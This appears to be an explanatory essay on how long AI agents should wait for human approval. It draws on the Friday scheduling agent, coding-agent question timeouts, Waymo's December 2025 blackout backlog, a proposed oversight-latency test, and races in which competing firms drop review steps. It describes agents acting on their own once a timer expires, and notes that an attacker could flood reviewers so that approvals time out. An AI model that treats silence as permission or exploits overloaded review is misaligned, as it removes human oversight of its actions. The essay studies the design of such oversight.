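The assumption that response times are memoryless matters a great deal. Scerri and colleagues found it a reasonable approximation for people moving around an office, but a long silence often means the person is away. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the user is at the desk, with a mean response time of five minutes, and a 20% chance that the user is out, with a mean of an hour. Each minute of delay reduces the decision's value by 0.5. After five and a half minutes of silence, the chance that the user is at the desk has fallen to 59%, and the chance of an answer is now too low to justify waiting. The agent should then decide for itself, even though the loss from each minute of delay has not changed.

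### Buying more time

Friday could also postpone the meeting. In the model, a fifteen-minute postponement reduces the cost of waiting to what it was fifteen minutes earlier, but adds a cost for inconveniencing everyone else. According to the second lemma, postponing is worthwhile only if the expected reduction in the cost of waiting is greater than this added cost.

In the example with accelerating costs and a mean response of five minutes, the agent would decide for itself after eight minutes without an answer. If it could instead postpone the meeting and reset the cost of waiting to its starting level, it would be in the same position as when it first asked. That position is worth 2.0 more than deciding now, so the agent should postpone if doing so costs less than 2.0. If the mean response were an hour, postponing would gain only 0.02, because the user would probably not answer in the extra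 time either. If the mean response were one minute, the agent would wait up to 40 minutes and would almost never need to postpone.

A postponement is therefore most useful when an answer is neither nearly certain nor very unlikely. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the value of a postponement for losses that rise exponentially with delay. A postponement has no value once the full loss from delay has happened, for instance after the meeting would have ended.

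If the penalty for postponing never rose, the agent in this example would have the same reason to postpone again after another eight minutes, and again after that. Each postponement would look sensible by itself, but users would end up with something like the meeting that moved almost 50 times. A third delay annoys people more than the first, and one long postponement may be better than many short ones, so the agent has to plan the whole sequence.

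The third lemma shows that any number of postponements can be optimal, depending on the combination of costs, response times and decision quality. Scerri and colleagues also generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and calculated the best strategy for each group. In 70% of cases, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control. When costs rose slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the best decision-maker and leave it there. When costs rose quickly, it was usually best to give that decision-maker a brief chance to answer and then let the agent act. The longest and most varied strategies occurred when costs rose at rates between these extremes.

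An interim action, such as sending a failing web service's new visitors to a second copy, makes the loss grow more slowly but doesn't return it to an earlier level. If the action cuts the loss per minute from 0.1*t* to 0.05*t* from the start, the best time limit rises from eight minutes to sixteen, and the value of asking rises from 2.0 to 2.8. The action is worth taking if its expense and any harm it might do total less than 0.8.

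### The second version in use

To choose among strategies, the researchers rebuilt Friday around a Markov decision process. This kind of model specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what happens next, so that a program can calculate the best action in every situation. Friday's model had 2,800 situations for each meeting, which differed in details such as the time, the user's location and the number of earlier postponements. It penalized contacting someone by phone more than opening a dialog box, and it did not allow a fourth postponement.

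Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of several simple strategies for users who stayed in one place:

| Meeting and user's location | Decide without asking | Ask and wait forever | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
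| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The user was an active participant in the small meetings and a passive one in the large ones. The losses are enormous because the model assumes that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so only their ranking should be taken seriously. For a passive participant who was away from the department, asking was no better than deciding alone. The real Friday mostly followed the strategy with the highest value in the model, though it often postponed the meeting once or twice before asking.

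Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, counting regular meetings cancelled because of travel. Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own. None of the four serious failures happened again, and the remaining mistakes were typically minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

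This is encouraging, but the users belonged to the research group that built the system, and there was no comparison group. The researchers acknowledge that users' feedback was subjective, which makes it hard to judge whether Friday's decisions were optimal. The redesign also introduced forward planning, a cap on postponements and explicit penalties for mistakes, so the improvement cannot be credited to better time limits alone.

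In further experiments with the model, as the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday first asked in more situations and then in fewer. When the penalty was low, Friday's mistakes about arrival times did little harm, so it could safely decide alone. When the penalty was very high, Friday could not risk getting no reply, so it decided alone even though its judgement was poor. Slow responses had a similar effect, and Friday stopped asking altogether once the expected response time was long enough.

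A simpler approach was good enough when conditions hardly changed. The group used auctions to choose presenters for its research meetings, and an agent had to decide when to stop waiting for bids or for the team leader's choice. Because the costs and the pattern of bids were similar each time, the researchers replaced the planning program with three lines of code that waited and then decided. In a test on the logs of three past auctions, the simple version would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the full program.

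### Rules that users added

Some users wanted guarantees about when Friday would ask them, so the researchers let them forbid or require certain actions in certain situations. Some users prohibited Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime. Users could also stop it from acting alone at meeting time if they were in the office. If Friday had already told colleagues whether the user would attend, another rule forced it to ask the user five minutes before the meeting.

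Friday first discarded every plan that could break one of these rules, then chose the remaining plan with the highest expected utility. It also avoided situations that might later leave it with only forbidden actions. When the researchers combined ten rules from all the users, they eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the version of the model they tested. No single user was able or willing to supply that many rules, so Friday still had to make most of its choices by calculation.

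Such a rule, like any enforced approval step, applies just as strictly when the user has lost their phone and a room full of people is waiting.

### Working while the question is open

An agent does not have to stop everything while it waits. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent that lacks a piece of information can ask its user and then keep searching for the answer in existing records. The user is available with the same probability in every period, so the response is memoryless. While the user is unavailable, an agent with no other work to do should search again if

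(chance that the search succeeds) × (cost of the user's time + cost of the expected wait) > cost of the search

In one of their examples, the records have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The user is available half the time. The agent incurs a penalty of 1 for each period of delay, 1 for the user's time to answer, and 0.1 for each search. It should keep searching until five attempts have failed, since each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer.

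An AI that has other work to do may have reason to ask sooner. If a purchasing agent still has to calculate delivery costs, it can ask its manager about the acceptable lead time and do the calculations while it waits. Searching the records before asking would delay the calculations. In another example, Wang and colleagues found that adding one unit of independent work raised the chance of the human having to answer, from 50% to 75%. Being able to withdraw a question can have the same effect. In their example, it lowered the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, although the human answered more often.

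Their agent can never finish a task by guessing, so the model does not show when the agent should stop waiting for the human. The model fits a missing delivery requirement better than a restart that becomes more urgent every minute.

Continuing to work is also risky if the answer could change the whole task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before discovering that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. In its experiments, clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the agent had completed 10% of the task. Clarifying the input kept some value until about halfway through. An agent that is unsure of the goal should therefore do only work that will be useful whatever the answer is.

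### What should silence mean?

A time limit works well if the agent's decision is nearly as good as the human's. Scerri and colleagues studied a strategy called *H*(5)*A*, which gives the human five minutes to answer before the agent decides. They found that its expected utility was high when the two decisions were nearly equal in quality, and very low when the human's was about ten times as good. If response times are exponentially distributed with a mean of five minutes, 37% of requests are still unanswered when the limit expires. The agent then decides all of these itself, and decides them poorly if its judgement is poor.

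When a time limit expires, the agent has no new evidence that its proposed action is right. A cancellation that was too risky to make alone at 14:00 is usually just as risky at 14:05. Only the harm from waiting has changed, so the agent should first look for a way to reduce it. When Pynadath did not answer, Friday could have postponed the research meeting by fifteen minutes instead of cancelling it. This would have inconvenienced the group but given him time to reply.

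If no interim action is available, the choice between acting and refusing depends on which mistake would do more harm. Refusing also protects reviewers who have more requests than they can read. If the action is easy to undo, the agent could take it and let the person reverse it later, which Scerri and colleagues suggested as an extension of their work. That is reasonable only if the person is likely to return while the action can still be undone.

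Makers of coding agents have recently faced the same choice. In 2026, Anthropic changed its agent Claude Code so that it no longer waited indefinitely for answers to its multiple-choice questions. In *make claude code wait for your answer again*, one user describes looking back at the screen to find that the agent had chosen an answer after 60 seconds and continued working. Thariq, the developer who made the change, explained that questions had been unexpectedly blocking long jobs, but he apologised and said the change should have been optional. He had not designed the questions as a safety check, but some users had come to rely on them as one. Anthropic then made waiting the default again and kept the time limit as a setting. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) recommends the setting to people who want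 the agent to keep working while they are away from the computer.

Software that applies one timer to every question ignores how much harm a wrong guess could do. A 60-second limit can be harmless when the agent is asking which of two file names the user prefers, because a wrong guess takes seconds to fix. The same limit can be dangerous when the agent is asking whether to delete a database, because the user's decision may be far better than the agent's. In the example where each minute of delay does more harm than the last, raising the difference in value between the two decisions from 4 to 40 would lengthen the best time limit from eight minutes to eighty.

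A timer can also run out while the user is still answering. The bug report *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* describes this happening in the code editor Cursor, which deleted the unfinished reply. OpenAI's coding agent Codex avoids this in its newer interface by removing the countdown as soon as the user opens the answer box or types something, according to *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026). Either action is good evidence that the user is present, and an answer in the next minute is then much more likely than it was before.

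The agent also needs to know why it has no answer. In *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, another Cursor user reports that the agent received the same message whether the user had deliberately skipped a question or never responded. Someone who skips a question may be content to let the agent choose, but someone who is away has expressed no view, so the agent should treat the question as still open.

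*AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system for coordinating many agents that keeps the question open in this way. When a time limit expires, the system does not treat the missing result as accepted. It can pass the unanswered question to the responsible agent's superior, along with the original objective and the available evidence. The superior can then ask for clarification, assign the work to another agent or remove the need for an answer. The office equivalent would be to ask a second administrator about the restart when the first does not respond. This helps only if the second administrator is likely to answer sooner and knows enough to decide well.

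In some systems, the agent does not decide how long to wait. OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, allows ten minutes for certain approvals, and the model cannot change the overall time limit that includes those ten minutes. Anthropic lets developers using its agent software keep a permission request open indefinitely, or set it aside and resume later if the program cannot stay running that long. An indefinite wait can leave an unattended job stuck permanently. Aident's *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a guide to disabling the 60-second timer in Codex, accepts that outcome for ambiguous decisions and advises users to define harmless defaults before starting a long run.

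## What happens when many requests reach few people?

A time limit on a request helps when the person who should answer is away. It helps less when a small team answers requests from a whole fleet, because requests can pile up even while everyone on the team is working quickly. This happened to Waymo, a driverless taxi company, in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

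A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which delayed the answers and added to the congestion.

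In a filing to the state regulator of paid driverless rides, Waymo (2026) reported that the first traffic signals failed at about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 17:00, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number. Cars that had sent requests stayed where they were, some of them at intersections, until someone answered. At 17:55, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

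The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 23:00. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its account of a March 2026 public hearing. That figure must refer to stops, since only 829 Waymo cars operated in the area. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, but in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve it.

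*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes how this affected their work. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 17:14. City staff called the company's first-responder hotline at 17:28, then again at 17:55 to ask when help would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. At 17:43, dispatchers called about a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue near a working fire, and one was still on hold ten minutes later. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor had meanwhile texted Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine on the same street.

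The backlog does not explain every problem, because another Waymo got in the way of firefighters at the burning substation at about 14:20, more than two hours before requests surged. The city also warns that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. It identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many because its staff were busy.

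Dispatchers also had to wait on the hotline. They made 31 calls to it, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline, so the overload that had stalled the cars also delayed help for emergency crews who needed a person to move one.

According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives at the hearing declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, the ratio of remote assistants to cars, or when the company would increase its capacity to respond. Two weeks earlier, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had given worldwide figures of about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, but the worldwide figures don't show how many assistants were available to San Francisco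 during the blackout. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven driverless-vehicle companies that the office questioned also refused to say how often remote staff intervene. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell how close the system normally runs to its limit.

### Why the wait grew so quickly

A made-up team shows how a queue can seem harmless until shortly before it fails. Suppose that ten assistants take an average of 30 seconds to answer each request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. These numbers are illustrative and are not Waymo's. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling AI agents, uses a standard formula for the time a request waits before anyone starts on it:

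mean wait = (chance that everyone is busy) / (capacity − arrival rate)

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that the time needed to answer them varies randomly. For the ten assistants, it gives these results:

| Requests per minute | Share of time each assistant is busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 0.8 seconds |
| 16 | 80% | 6 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 20 seconds |
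| 19 | 95% | 50 seconds |

Between the first row and the last, requests rise by just over half and the wait becomes about 65 times as long. Once requests arrive faster than the team can answer them, the queue keeps growing. If 30 arrive every minute for half an hour, the backlog grows by ten a minute and reaches 300. The last car to ask during that half hour waits 15 minutes.

The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 12 a minute, the team can clear only eight a minute from the backlog and needs another 37 minutes to finish it. San Francisco received most of its reports between 18:00 and 20:00, after Waymo had suspended the service. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the company should have suspended it as soon as the cars began having problems. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw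 no sign of a fault in the cars' software. In the made-up example, every minute that managers cut from the surge spares the team 18 requests, which would take all ten assistants almost a minute to answer.

On an ordinary day, cars send requests for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van in one street and a burst pipe in another, so the requests mostly even out. If 12 arrive per minute on average and the cars send them independently, the chance that 30 or more arrive in any given minute is about nine in a million. A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to send a request at the same time, so this calculation no longer applies. The team of ten assistants can no longer keep up once each car sends requests about 1.7 times as often as usual, though a manager looking at months of data from ordinary days would conclude that ten were plenty.

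An emergency can also slow each answer. If a confusing scene takes 45 seconds to assess instead of 30, the ten assistants can handle only about 13 requests a minute. At the usual 12 requests a minute, the average wait would then rise from less than one second to 30 seconds, even with no additional requests.

Stalled cars can also create further requests. Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. He speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Faster transmission could have saved almost no time, because Waymo puts the median one-way delay between a car and a remote assistant at 150 to 250 milliseconds, depending on the country where the assistant works.

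### Reducing the number of questions

Waymo responded mainly by making its cars request confirmation less often. It wrote in its blog post that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The checks had worked in smaller outages. By the end of January 2026, according to its filing, Waymo could mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the signals are dark and reduces the number of requests. It had also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals so that staff could react sooner.

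The backlog formed because hundreds of cars sent nearly the same question at once, so one person who knows about the power cut can settle much of it for all of them by marking the region. In the staffing example, halving the surge from 30 requests a minute to 15 would reduce the mean wait to about four seconds with the same ten assistants. Without that change, the company would need more than 15 assistants just to stop the queue from growing, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Besanson makes a similar point about AI agents in general, arguing that when a queue is saturated, an agent that anticipates the rules and halves its requests can help more than additional staff would.

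The drawback is that a flaw in the rules for a blacked-out region affects every car there, while an assistant who wrongly confirms one crossing puts only one car at risk. The 7,000 crossings offer only limited reassurance, because the total does not separate those a person confirmed from those the cars made alone.

Waymo also promised staffing changes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a company representative told the hearing that it could increase the supply of remote assistants to match demand, though another could not say how many people it had added for surges. The company also told the city that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems. From July 2026, a state law required a person to answer the first responders' hotline within 30 seconds. That requirement does not limit how long a car may wait for a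 remote assistant to answer its own request.

Evidence from later in 2026 does not settle whether the new rules work. In May, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. In August, they approved the company's expansion to more of the state, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout, but the staff ruled that its objection fell outside their review. That review covered whether Waymo's written passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements, not how the cars perform at dark signals.

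Two later emergencies had other causes. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that robotaxis ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July. On 18 November, a storm flooded the streets, and *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several cars causing jams because they could not get through the water. This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before it paused the service at around 11:00, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. That suggests the company had become more prepared to take cars off the road early, although a forecast storm gives more warning than a substation fire.

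A fault that came to light the same month is more relevant to dark signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. During the blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections, where a car that no longer asks for confirmation has to interpret the officer's signals without help. The fleet had also grown by about half since February, so the same rule for when to ask would now produce about 50% more requests.

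### When is an answer too slow?

Besanson offers a test for whether a system can rely on people to approve its actions. In his design, anyone who writes a rule that sends an action to a person must also state the action's reversibility window, or how long people have to undo it safely. If the expected wait for approval is longer than this window, he considers the step too slow to count as human oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, and Besanson argues that an organisation can therefore measure from its queue whether a human is in the loop.

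His main example is an agent that places orders with suppliers. If an order is worth at least €50,000, the software holds it for up to 600 seconds while a manager approves, rejects or changes it. If the manager changes the order, the software checks it against all the rules again. If nobody replies in time, the software rejects the order.

An organisation whose queue fails the test could hire more people, block that kind of action, or have the agent ask earlier. Asking earlier leaves more time for an answer, but it usually means asking about more cases, including some that would have resolved themselves. Besanson warns that a stricter rule for when to ask lengthens the queue, and that the effect becomes severe when staff are nearly always busy.

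Comparing the window with the average wait is also too lenient. Suppose the ten assistants receive 19 requests a minute and the window is one minute. The mean wait of 50 seconds passes the test, yet about 30% of requests wait more than a minute before anyone looks at them. The formula also leaves out the 30 seconds an assistant needs to answer, which brings the average to 80 seconds. A safer test would compare the window with the whole approval latency and limit the share of answers that may come too late.

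The test is harder to apply to an action that the software is holding, because there is nothing to undo yet. While the agent waits, what matters is how quickly the delay does irreversible harm. A delay of 600 seconds will rarely matter for a large order of office furniture. But a car that stops in front of an ambulance starts doing such harm almost at once, and moving it 40 minutes later does not give the patient that time back. The designer therefore has to estimate two windows, one for the action and one for the wait.

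### Refusal as the default

Besanson argues that when nobody can answer in time, the system should treat the action as refused. If it treated silence as approval, the check would disappear whenever the reviewers were overloaded, which is when mistakes may be most likely. An attacker could also get a harmful action past the reviewers by flooding them with requests.

The choice of default matters much more when requests exceed what the assistants can handle. Suppose that, in the staffing example, a request expires if no assistant starts on it within a minute. At 12 requests a minute, about one in 29,000 would expire, so the default would rarely apply. At 30 a minute, the assistants can answer only 20, so one request in three would expire. The default would then determine the outcome of those requests, even though designers chose it for rare lapses and may never have tested it under these conditions.

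Refusing permission by default works for the purchasing agent, which can place the order later. A car refused permission to cross a dark intersection stays where it is, possibly in a lane that other drivers need. Waymo's cars did roughly this, waiting until they got an answer. One stopped car might be acceptable if it avoids a collision, but hundreds of long stops in one evening blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and the default gave the cars no way to end them.

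Smith had been arguing for years that the engineering standard for automated driving should define the minimum requirements for a low-risk state. In his view, a system that just pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not be classed as able to handle its own failures. By that reasoning, a stopped car is not safe until it is out of the way of traffic.

The blackout does not show that a car should cross when its request goes unanswered. Some of the cars may have asked because they could not tell whether another vehicle was going to stop, and a collision can kill someone. With a third of requests expiring, even a small risk per crossing would recur many times in an evening. A better default would be an interim action that the car can take safely without approval, such as pulling over before the intersection. Waymo eventually told its whole fleet to pull over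 and park, but by then some cars had been waiting in traffic. Where there is nowhere to pull over, the designer has to compare the risk of crossing with the harm of staying, and that comparison changes as the queue behind the car grows.

Besanson's argument against automatic approval still holds in this case, but his conclusion that refusal is the safe default is true only if refusing leaves a safe situation. His test of the design did not cover cases where refusal is unsafe, because it used a simulated purchasing task, in which a failed order does not leave a road blocked.

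### Which question should come first?

When staff cannot answer everything at once, the order in which they answer matters. Wang and colleagues study this for one person supervising several agents, each missing a piece of information. Each agent can search, ask or carry on with other work, as in their single-agent model, but the person answers at most one question per period.

In their example of an agent that asks sooner because it has other work to do, each period of delay, each notification and each answer cost 1, and a search cost 0.1. The person was available half the time, and a search had a 50% chance of finding the answer. The average total costs, which follow from the model, are close:

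| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The best choice changes because searching first uses up a period when the agent could have done its other work while the person answered. Wang and colleagues also tested settings with repeated searches, and in at least 88% of them, an additional period of work increased the number of answers the person had to give. Asking more often can therefore be the right choice for an agent's own task while making every other agent wait longer.

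A common way to manage such a queue is to give each question a priority score based on its task's urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer without help. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated separately for each task can always put the right question first. In their example, the person is always available and a single search reveals whether the records contain the answer. Task A has a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that its answer is in the records. Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance. Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the person can resolve it.

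| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first because it is urgent. B's search will probably fail, but B then waits only one more period. Adding C reverses the order, even though A and B are unchanged. If the person still answers A first, B and C will probably both need the person next, and one will have to wait. Answering B first gives A time to search, and A will probably find its own answer, leaving the person free for C. Any score that ranks A above B when they are the only two tasks will rank them wrongly when C arrives.

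To account for this, Wang and colleagues calculate a price for each pair of tasks. It is the additional cost that the two tasks incur because they share one person instead of having one each. If neither task can proceed without the person, the price is

price of sharing = (smaller delay cost per period) / (chance that the person is available in a period)

If the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the price is 1/0.5 = 2, because the less urgent task waits two more periods on average.

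A search that would not benefit an agent's own task enough can still be worthwhile if it shortens another agent's wait. Suppose that a search succeeds 24% of the time and the person is available in a quarter of periods. A search counts as a loss of 1.5, an answer as a loss of 0.5 and each period of delay as a loss of 1. For an agent that has already asked and has nothing else to do, a successful search would save 0.5 for the answer and 4 for the expected wait. The expected gain is 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, which is less than 1.5, so the agent should not search. If a second agent is stuck waiting for the same person, a successful search also saves that agent four periods. The expected gain rises to 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, so the first agent should search.

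In each period, their method estimates the total cost of each plan by adding the prices for all pairs to the cost of each task alone, then chooses the plan with the lowest total. They tested it on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks. On average, it cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 31% less than asking in random order, and 29% less than searching once and then asking. It came within 0.07% of the best possible cost.

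Most of that saving came from planning when to search and when to ask. A version of the method that planned each task carefully but ignored the prices cost only about 1% more to run on these small groups. The prices mattered more as more tasks competed for the same person, saving an average of 12% with 48 tasks.

Wang and colleagues then had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a scripted human to answer their questions. When the human was rarely available and searching was expensive, the method with prices cost an average of 11% less than the version without them. There were only ten groups and their results varied widely, but the model had predicted a similar saving of 9%. When the human was always available and searching was expensive, agents in both versions asked every question without searching, and the costs were the same.

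The method needs good estimates of the probability that the person is available. When the researchers made it underestimate that probability by 0.2, it did slightly worse on average than the version without prices, and in the worst case it did 10% worse than the optimum. An emergency is likely to make such estimates less accurate. The model also starts with a fixed set of tasks, whereas new requests kept arriving during the blackout.

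Its tasks delay one another only by competing for the person's time. On a street, a stopped car also holds up the cars behind it, including some that already have their answers. The person may therefore need to answer the car at the front of the line first, even if it is empty and in no hurry.

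## What if a rival acts first?

A failing web service gets worse by itself, but when two firms compete, the cost of delay also depends on what the other firm does. The purchasing agent described earlier, with a fixed 5% chance per minute of losing a batch of parts to a rival, should wait no more than 6.7 minutes for approval. If the rival drops its own approval step and that chance rises to 20% a minute, the limit falls to 1.7 minutes. The first firm may then drop its approval step too, which leaves the rival even less time to wait.

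### A game that both sides lose

Suppose the batch is worth 10, and each of two manufacturers decides in advance whether its agent must ask a manager or can act at once. If only one agent acts at once, its firm gets the whole batch. Otherwise the firms split it. Each unreviewed order does an expected harm of 4 to each firm, because it may contain a mistake that disrupts a supplier they both depend on. A manager's review prevents that harm.

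| | Firm B asks | Firm B acts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A asks | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −4, B gets 6 |
| Firm A acts | A gets 6, B gets −4 | A gets −3, B gets −3 |

If B asks, A gets 6 by acting and 5 by asking. If B acts, A loses 3 by acting and 4 by asking. Acting is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both act and each loses 3, although each could have had 5 if both had asked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes similar pressure on AI developers, who risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing.

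By acting, a firm gets 5 more of the prize than it would by asking, whatever the other firm does, because acting turns a tie into a win or a loss into a tie. But it also suffers the harm from its own order, so it will act if that harm is below 5 and ask if it is above 5. The worst results come just below this threshold. If the harm is 4.9, both firms act and each loses 4.8. If the harm is 5.1, both ask and each gets 5, so a slightly more dangerous action leaves both firms much better off.

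The figures in the table are for a rival that definitely wants the parts. If there is only some chance that it does, acting gains 5 multiplied by that chance and still causes 4 in harm, so acting is worthwhile only if the chance is above 80%. A firm that puts the chance at 90% when it is 30% will skip the review and lose 2.5 on average. Asking the supplier whether anyone else wants the parts could therefore be worth more than a faster approval.

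### Liability and shared rules

Liability can change the choice by making each firm pay for the harm it does to the other. In this game, a firm no longer gains by acting if it must compensate its rival for more than a quarter of that harm, because its own order then costs it more than 5. This works only if the injured firm can show whose order caused the damage and the other firm can afford to pay.

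Research on liability and safety gives mixed results. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses. Making the supplier liable for accidents can raise or lower total investment in safety, depending on how accident costs behave. In one case, only the supplier's fees change, because it passes the liability on to its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that, in studies of other products, greater liability sometimes had little or no effect on safety.

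A shared rule requiring review would also work if the expected penalty for breaking it were above 1, so a regulator that caught a quarter of violations would need a fine above 4. If only one firm promised to review, it would get −4 and its rival would get 6.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar gap between one-sided restraint and a common rule among AI laboratories. In the model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of a catastrophe. If they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, with a 4% chance. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario,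 so the comparison is an illustration and not a forecast.

When a single laboratory in the model slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

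### Shortening the review

A firm can also respond to a rival by reviewing for less time. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied the general problem of two firms that each want to wait but do not want to be second. According to Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, they assume that the cost of adopting the technology falls over time, a firm cannot undo its decision, the first adopter gains more than the second, and each firm sees immediately when the other adopts.

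Suppose firms A and B each review an order for parts before placing it. A longer review catches more mistakes, so ordering first after *t* minutes is worth *t*, up to a peak of 10 at minute ten. Ordering second is worth 4. If A plans to order at minute ten, B can order just before and get almost 10 instead of 4. A would then do better to order slightly before B, and the same reasoning keeps moving the order earlier until minute four, when going first is worth no more than going second. Each firm ends up with 4, and competition has removed six minutes of useful review.

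Fudenberg and Tirole proved that this threat leaves two firms with equal payoffs, though the result does not always hold for larger groups. They also found that both firms can wait if the gain from going first is small enough. In the example, if ordering together at minute twenty is worth 11 to each firm, neither has a reason to order earlier, because going first yields at most 10. Both could still rush to order at minute four if each expects the other to do so. If ordering together were worth only 9, the firms would not both wait for the long review.

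A manager may be able to cut a ten-minute review to four minutes, but not to four seconds. If competition forces the firm to place the order within seconds, it has to give up the review altogether.

### Unequal rivals

In the examples so far, the two firms are equally able. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI between teams that differ in ability and can each give up some safety for speed. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. It then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, it gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much teams mind losing. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

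If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take more risks when they have more rivals, when they mind losing more, and when capability matters less to the result. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
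|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more makes this race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut safety. For five teams with no such knowledge, halving *e* to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects so that losing matters less.

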